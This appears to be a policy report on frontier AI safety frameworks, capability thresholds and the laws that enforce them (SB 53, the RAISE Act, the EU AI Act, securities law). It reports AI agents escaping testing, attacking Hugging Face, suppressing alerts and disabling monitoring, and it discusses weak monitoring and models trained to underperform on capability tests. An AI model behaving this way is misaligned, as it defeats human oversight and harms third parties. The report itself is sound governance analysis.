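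Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare three options in GovAI's analysis. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used an exception to get around it, which would have rewarded staff for arguing that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and report more about its models. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to prefer the third option, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow in practice. They also valued the added reporting.

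Their strongest objection is about public attention. If Anthropic had paused or released a model in open breach of its promise, journalists and regulators would have noticed. A long report that concludes the risk is unacceptable but justifies releasing the model would attract much less notice. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reporting.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat as binding. By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had met two of them. One required it only to launch ambitious security research projects, not to complete them. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. It also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

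### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its safeguards in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can prevent less of the harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere.

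How much less depends on how many attackers would switch. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI in a year, OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI considers lowering its figure to 61 per cent, which would still be more protective than the rival's.

| Where the attackers go | Successful attempts, OpenAI at 99% | Successful attempts, OpenAI at 61% |
|---|---|---|
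| All use the rival's model | 400 | 400 |
| Half use each model | 205 | 395 |

If every attacker uses the weaker system, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent nothing, so relaxing them does no harm. If half of them stay with OpenAI, out of habit or because its model is better, relaxing the safeguards nearly doubles the number of successful attempts. OpenAI would have to estimate how many would stay itself, while it had a commercial reason to want a low figure.

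The duty to announce any change is the most useful part of the clause, because it would let outsiders challenge the estimate. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

Anthropic had a similar exception earlier, although few people noticed it. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, a footnote extended the exception to any case in which another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case.

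Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore conditional for more than a year before the company dropped it. Many readers thought it was binding, and GovAI writes that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The company gained trust from that impression even though the footnote made the promise conditional. This fits strategic ambiguity fairly well, although the footnote was public.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any much better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

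Clauses like these can reinforce each other. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of one careless rival, other developers could cite that decision as a reason to relax theirs. Google DeepMind has also written that its framework would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

### OpenAI's changes in August and November 2026

OpenAI's most recent changes have made its rules stricter. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It did so because of the July attack on Hugging Face, which had surprised OpenAI's own officials.

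In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. It also reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. Its frontier training runs no longer have live access to the internet.

Reviewing models before staff use them addresses a weakness in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under which a model with High capability mainly needs safeguards against misuse before its public release. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested, before any release. But OpenAI introduced these newer rules through announcements and still appears to be using the 2025 framework, including the unclear clause it interpreted in its own favour when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

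### GPT-5.4 Pro

A developer can avoid a rule without changing it by deciding that the rule doesn't cover a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 in two versions, GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card was for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics on an online AI safety forum objected that OpenAI had released its strongest model without a card.

The critics had written that Pro "has no system card", and a reader then pointed out that people might take this to mean GPT-5.4 had none at all. The critics revised their summary to make clear that a card existed but did not cover Pro.

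Whether a separate card was necessary depends on how Pro differs from Thinking. Developers often build such versions by giving the same model more computing power for each answer, for example by running it several times and selecting the best result. If Pro works this way, OpenAI could reasonably argue that tests of Thinking cover most of what matters, because both versions would have the same knowledge and safeguards built for one should largely work for the other.

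Extra computing power can still change a threshold finding. Suppose the standard version solves a difficult hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts. A version that makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a successful one would solve it 83 per cent of the time. If the indicative threshold were 50 per cent, only the stronger version would exceed it. Tests of the standard version could cover both only if the testers allowed it about as much computing power as the stronger version uses.

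OpenAI could have resolved most of this by briefly explaining how the two versions were related and why the results carried over. Google's first response to questions about its updated Deep Think mode similarly relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro. In both cases the company published less evidence for the stronger version, when a safety framework should lead it to publish more.

### From thresholds to overall judgments of risk

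Under version 3.0, Anthropic relies less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on its own assessment of the overall risk its models pose. The advantage is that a threshold finding concerns only what a model can do, while a Risk Report also covers the safeguards, the model's tendency to misbehave and how staff use it. The reports also include some unreleased models, which system cards normally do not.

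The disadvantage is that the conclusion may be a word such as "low". In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models with access to an organisation's systems as "very low". In August it raised this to "low", mainly because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If "very low" meant one chance in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 100, the risk had risen tenfold, but if "very low" meant one in 200, it had only doubled. Anthropic itself decides whether the change obliges it to do anything new.

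METR has now reviewed several of these judgments using inside information, and has tended to accept the conclusions while criticising the support for them. Its first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI automating research. That claim rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside check can therefore lead a developer to correct its reasoning, though in this case only after the models were in use.

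Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's case on misalignment in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

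Anthropic's new approach is open to a serious criticism. The company moved away from capability thresholds partly because it was becoming hard to show that a model was below them. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the overall risk judgment still depends on showing that they are limited. That judgment would also become unsafe to rely on as soon as a more capable model arrived, and there would be no fixed capability level at which the company had to stop relying on it.

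The public version of the August report gave too favourable an impression on at least one point. It left out some examples that had led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might show an attacker or a misaligned model how to avoid detection. But without them, outside readers would probably trust the monitoring more than they should.

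METR's review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A later review had much better access but could publish less of what it found. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported, with less confidence than before, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. The disagreement shows why an overall judgment cannot fully replace a threshold, because a reader who knew only that both organisations called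 the risk low would not have known that they differed on whether the models had reached the warning threshold.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was heavily redacted. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

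Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description. It had not made such a finding when it invited METR's reviews, so that rule did not require them. Such reviews may soon become compulsory. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new warning in the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

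## What the law requires of capability claims

Until 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked criticism but had no specific legal duty to follow it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it doesn't set how demanding those frameworks must be. Each developer therefore writes the rule that the state can later enforce against it, which gives it a reason to write loosely. European law, securities law and older consumer-protection law cover some of what SB 53 leaves out. California relied mainly on the older consumer-protection law when it sued OpenAI in November.

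### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

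These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include choosing safeguards based on the results of those assessments, using outside evaluators, and managing the risks of models the company uses internally.

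Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for "severe" harm at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework. Which of OpenAI's promises the state can enforce may depend on which document counts as its framework under SB 53.

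The definition is also narrower because it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a human hacker cause $2 billion in damage would fall outside that part of the definition, although it could well meet OpenAI's High threshold.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified", so whether a model like GPT-5.4 Pro counts would depend partly on the company's own criteria. The developer must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries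 through a records request.

A developer may change its framework at any time without approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prevent a developer from raising a capability threshold so that fewer models reach it.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that violates its framework or the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

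### The incentive to promise less precisely

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, promises certain safeguards once Heron solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. Heron solves 70 per cent, and the company releases it without the safeguards. To prove a violation, the Attorney General needs little more than the score and the release date. If the company had promised safeguards once Heron could "significantly" help attackers, both sides would hire experts to argue about what "significantly" means.

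If the state had a 90 per cent chance of winning a case over the precise promise and a 10 per cent chance over the vague one, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $900,000 for the precise promise and $100,000 for the vague one. The difference is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company the law covers, so the fine alone is a weak reason to be vague. It is also a weak reason to comply, because if the safeguards cost $60 million, paying the fine would be much cheaper. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the total could be higher if a court counted many. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, and both are more likely if they break a precise promise than a vague one.

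There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic replaced its firm commitments on future safeguards less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons and had begun adding exceptions in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the law.

California's legislature considered stricter wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that required developers to set out their testing procedures "in specific detail" and explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The committee also proposed that developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, and that outside auditors check their compliance every year from 2030. The final law requires neither the audits nor the specific detail. It does require developers to summarise their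 assessment results, which covers much of what the proposed disclosure would have revealed, but a summary can be very short. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had not reached High for self-improvement, but did not give the value of the indicative threshold.

### What limits that incentive

SB 53's good-faith exception protects only statements, not failure to follow a framework, which is a separate violation. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI could defend its statement that the safeguards were unnecessary by showing that it sincerely and reasonably believed this. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, that belief would not excuse the missing safeguards, though it might reduce the penalty.

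A court would not have to accept a developer's own reading of its framework. The legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes. Judges also often interpret an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, though they might not apply that rule to a framework, which isn't a contract. A developer that relies on vague wording is therefore taking some legal risk.

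The word "misleading" also covers some statements that are literally true. If a company announced that its model had passed every safety test but left out that it had dropped the hardest one, the announcement could break the law. The ban applies to both interviews and system cards, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework. Most milestone claims are about none of these, so SB 53 is better suited to punishing a developer for understating a danger than for exaggerating an ability. Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era", for example, would probably fall outside the ban even if it were badly exaggerated.

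Proving that a company misled people usually requires its internal records. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the redacted passages for five years. If testers agreed that a model had reached a threshold and management then published something vaguer, the Attorney General would have a reasonable chance of finding out.

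### New York and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

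The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied however a developer worded its own framework, so vague drafting would have given the developer much less protection. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

The European Union sets more conditions for the thresholds themselves. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

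Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories divide the main systemic risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the current model has not reached. Signatories must also explain and justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin.

These conditions address several of the problems described earlier. A tier defined by "reasonably hardened targets" would not be measurable unless the developer also specified how to test for it. The requirement for an unreached tier would make it harder for a developer to do what Anthropic did in May 2025, when it announced that a model did not need the next set of safeguards, which it had not yet publicly defined. The safety margin matters for results such as Claude Opus 4.5's score of 1.97 against a mark of 2, which leaves almost no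 room for error.

Developers still choose the tiers. They send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public receives summaries at most. The Code therefore gives officials more to check than SB 53 does, but it may not help outside researchers much.

### What officials can check in December 2026

No law in the table below requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

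| Law | Status | Before release | After release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer publishes its assessments by the day of release | Attorney General can investigate and sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Attorney General will be able to sue | $3 million for a repeat violation |
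| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines and evaluations since August 2026 | Signatories of the Code report to the AI Office | Commission can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documentation is insufficient or a scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to the model through an API (a software connection) or access to the source code. Constantin points out that these powers apply only once a model is on the market.

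The US federal government can examine a model earlier, but only if the developer agrees. According to Constantin, an executive order of June 2026 allows a developer to share a model with agencies for up to 30 days before releasing it widely, but does not authorise mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government therefore has a kind of capability threshold that no developer wrote, but outsiders can't see it, and developers whose models reach it don't have to take part. Brockman told reporters that the government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. This was limited reassurance, because the government had no power to withhold approval.

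Congress could change what state law requires, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November.

### Claims made to investors

Securities law covers many claims that SB 53 does not, because it applies to anything important to an investment, including how capable a model is. The main anti-fraud rule in the United States, Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to private share sales as well as public ones.

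Courts make an exception for puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, so here too a speaker takes less legal risk by being vague. "Welcome to the AGI era" would probably count as puffery, but a claimed score of 99.9 per cent on a named test would not, because it is either true or false.

The exception doesn't cover every vague claim. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Brockman's "I think we're there" was clearly a personal opinion. OpenAI took more risk when it announced that it had built an automated research intern "according to our measurements", because a reader would reasonably assume the measurements existed and supported the claim. If they didn't, the lack of an agreed definition of "intern" might not protect the company.

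In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's failure to disclose something violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes one of its statements misleading. A company that never discusses its threshold findings with investors therefore faces less legal risk under this rule than one that mentions only the reassuring findings.

American regulators have acted against exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were in fact making by hand. These cases were about whether the AI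 existed or did the work at all. It would be much harder to prove that a company had committed fraud by calling a very capable model AGI.

The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts doesn't apply to a first offering. A company preparing one therefore has good reason to disclose unwelcome possibilities in those documents.

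Anthropic appears to have done this in its October 2026 filing, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning is consistent with the company's August Risk Report, which judged that the definition had not yet been met, but it tells investors more clearly how close the company thought it might be. A theory of strategic ambiguity that assumed companies always reassure investors would predict the opposite. The warning does fit the company's incentives, since disclosing a risk protects it if investors later sue.

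"May" can also mislead. In 2021, a federal appeals court held in a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, that describing a risk as merely possible can deceive investors if the risk has already happened. Anthropic's warning would have had the same defect if the company had concluded internally that it already met the definition. There is no sign that it had, although METR found in November that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

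Securities law may still encourage vague *commitments*. If a company tells investors it will pause development at a certain threshold and then doesn't, those investors can point to a specific statement that proved wrong. Courts are usually more forgiving of goals and aspirations. Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company describes as non-binding, would be harder to sue over than its former promise to pause.

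### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The filing describes about 700 AI agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

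The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute in its caption, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" can include breaches of other laws, so the state could still argue in this case that OpenAI violated SB 53.

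SB 53 does not clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. The July 2025 draft would also have counted damage to property. SB 53 separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

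Bonta's case relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but the accusation is broader, and the complaint's introduction doesn't tie it to a capability threshold or to the Preparedness Framework.

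A developer's warning about AI capabilities can later be evidence that it knew the danger, even if the warning once showed responsibility or advertised a powerful model. The complaint notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited two of the company's recent disclosures, one that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and another that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

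Lawyers at other developers may conclude that publishing less about what their models can do is safer, but the case also shows the risk of that approach. According to Xinhua, the filing alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. Bonta is using both the company's candour and its alleged silence against it. A court's view of which matters more could affect how openly developers report their findings.

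Capability tests need a model with its safeguards removed, because a threshold finding based only on a heavily restricted version would be much less reliable. The complaint criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards while it trains and tests its models, but Bonta has a stronger argument when he objects that OpenAI tested such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. Bonta describes the company as much less cooperative and alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The court has not yet decided which account is right.

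The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court could count misleading statements instead. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted individual deceptive communications and ordered the company to pay about $302 million. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI pay restitution, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and change its practices.

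Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Like much of Bonta's case, the suit concerns the difference between what a company knew and what it told the public. A state can sue over that difference without an AI-specific law.

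### OpenAI's proposals to extend SB 53

Three months before Bonta sued, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, it proposed that the law require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training or testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

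OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would not necessarily have weakened capability thresholds, because the Code's conditions for them are stricter than California's. But a developer could sign the Code without following it, and California would have given up its own power to check. The legislature allowed a much narrower substitute, letting developers follow an approved federal standard for reporting incidents.

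Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by imposing costs that OpenAI could afford more easily than smaller rivals. He thought the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. This objection is weaker while the framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if California extended them to smaller ones.

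OpenAI had another reason to make the proposals. It was already building such monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would force its large competitors to accept similar expense and delays. Making the proposals could also show regulators that the company had learned from the incident. Neither motive makes the proposals bad policy. If they had been law in July, California could have sued over the monitoring failures without having to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. But the proposals would not require developers to define their capability thresholds more precisely or publish the scores behind their findings.

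## How to write thresholds and claims that can be checked

Developers still write their own capability thresholds under both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer could give outsiders most of what they need to check its findings without waiting for better science. The table lists seven things a framework could state, each with a case in which omitting it caused a dispute or left readers uninformed.

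| What the framework should state | What happened, or could happen, without it |
|---|---|
| The baseline and the user | OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity refers to "existing" bottlenecks but gives no date and names no attacker |
| The test and the required success rate | OpenAI found Astra below High for self-improvement without publishing the score that would have counted as a warning |
| What to do when results are inconclusive | Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 was below a threshold on a ratio of 1.97 against a mark of 2 |
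| A deadline for the finding | A developer could leave a model at "cannot rule out" for months |
| Which versions of a model the finding covers | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| When a change to the framework takes effect | Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model |
| How a public claim fits the finding | OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" three days after finding Astra below High |

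To state which models a finding covers, a developer needs a rule for telling one model from another. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, which METR does not present as its own recommendation. It treats everything built from the same pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model. The developer runs quick tests at set points, such as after each later stage of training and before giving the model new tools. It carries out a full assessment before release and after any material change in capability, and usually repeats it every six months for its most capable models. Under such a policy, OpenAI would have had to assess GPT-5.4 Pro if extra computing power made it materially more capable than the version it had tested.

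A deadline works best if it runs from an event that outsiders can later date, such as the first completed test. Otherwise a developer can delay the finding by delaying the evaluation. For automated AI research, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes confidential reports to the federal government every quarter, and within four business days of any material change.

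### Changing the rule while a model is under test

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, offers a useful model for changing thresholds. It would let a federal official raise the levels of spending and computing power at which a developer comes under the law. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. The bill's requirements for changing a developer's own framework are much weaker. The developer could change it at any time and publish a justification within 30 days, as in California.

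A framework could say that when a developer loosens a threshold or safeguard, the change applies only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes it. Tightened rules could apply immediately. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its standard on insiders in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

The drawback of strict change control is that a badly worded rule would be as binding as a good one. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" gave significant help with novel biological weapons if one took the threshold "at face value". Anterola and colleagues quote this passage and note that Anthropic considered such a reading too literal and planned to revise the wording. Under strict change control, the company would have had to report that the model had reached the threshold, even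 though it believed the danger was absent. A framework could allow for such mistakes by letting an outside reviewer approve an exception, with the reason published.

### When a claim and a finding seem to conflict

Published proposals for audits and disclosure seem to overlook the last practice in the table, a duty to reconcile public claims with threshold findings. The duty could apply when an executive or an official post describes an ability that a reasonable listener would place at or above a threshold, but the developer has found that the model is below it. Within 14 days, the developer would publish what the claim meant, what evidence supported it and why the finding still stood. If it could not, it would have to correct the claim or reopen the finding.

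When OpenAI announced its research intern, it left out an estimate of how much more research its staff completed than they would have with their 2024 tools. The duty would have required OpenAI to publish that estimate. It would not have covered Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era", because no threshold mentions AGI.

Such a duty might make executives more guarded, and the public could lose some candid warnings along with the boasts. Limiting the duty to claims about the areas a framework tracks would reduce this problem. A developer that already had evidence for its claim could also write the explanation easily.

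### One threshold, rewritten

OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that removes bottlenecks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". METR's sample policy has a version that is easier to check. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The clause below builds on METR's version, but its other figures are invented.

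> A model reaches High if it completes at least half of a set of network attacks that would each take a median professional eight hours with the tools of 2021, when the user has no hacking experience and supplies only the name of the target. The model attempts each of 60 such attacks once, with its refusals removed and a budget of 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt. The target networks have current updates and working intrusion detection, and an outside evaluator writes the attacks and keeps them secret. The developer treats the model as High unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate lies below 50 per cent. The developer publishes its finding and the score within 30 days of the first attempt, and treats the model as High until then. The finding covers every version from the same pre-training run, and the evaluator tests the strongest. If the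 developer loosens a clause, the new version applies only to models whose training begins after it is published. The developer explains any public claim that appears to conflict with the finding within 14 days.

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, completes 24 of the 60 attacks, and that its predecessor completed 20.

| Question | OpenAI's wording | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
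| Were the targets hard enough? | Arguable, because "reasonably hardened" has no definition | Yes, if the networks match the description |
| Is 40 per cent enough? | No success rate to compare it with | The interval runs from 29 to 53 per cent, so the test does not rule out 50 |
| Does the predecessor matter? | Perhaps, if "existing" bottlenecks are those left after its release | No, because the baseline is 2021 |
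| What is the finding? | Either answer is defensible | Treat Heron as High |

The interval uses the same formula as the earlier example of 41 bugs. The rule for uncertain results means that a model counts as High at 23 or more attacks, although the nominal mark is 30.

This will produce false alarms. If a model's true success rate were 35 per cent, it would complete 23 or more attacks about a third of the time. But the opposite mistake becomes rare. A model with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent would fail to trigger the safeguards in about 2.5 per cent of tests, compared with 45 per cent if the developer required 30 successes.

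A developer can reduce the cost of false alarms by testing more. If Heron completed 240 of 600 attacks, the interval would run only from 36 to 44 per cent, and the developer could drop the extra safeguards. If those safeguards cost $5 million a month and the larger test cost $2 million, the test would pay for itself in less than two weeks.

A published test can also become a target, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Here the developer may want a low score, so it could train a model to fail the tested tasks while leaving its wider hacking skills intact. For this reason, the clause has an outside evaluator write the attacks and keep them secret. The evaluator should also replace them regularly and check that each new set is as hard as the old one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, recommends combining fixed benchmarks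 with refreshed and adversarial tests, and treating capability thresholds as one kind of evidence among several.

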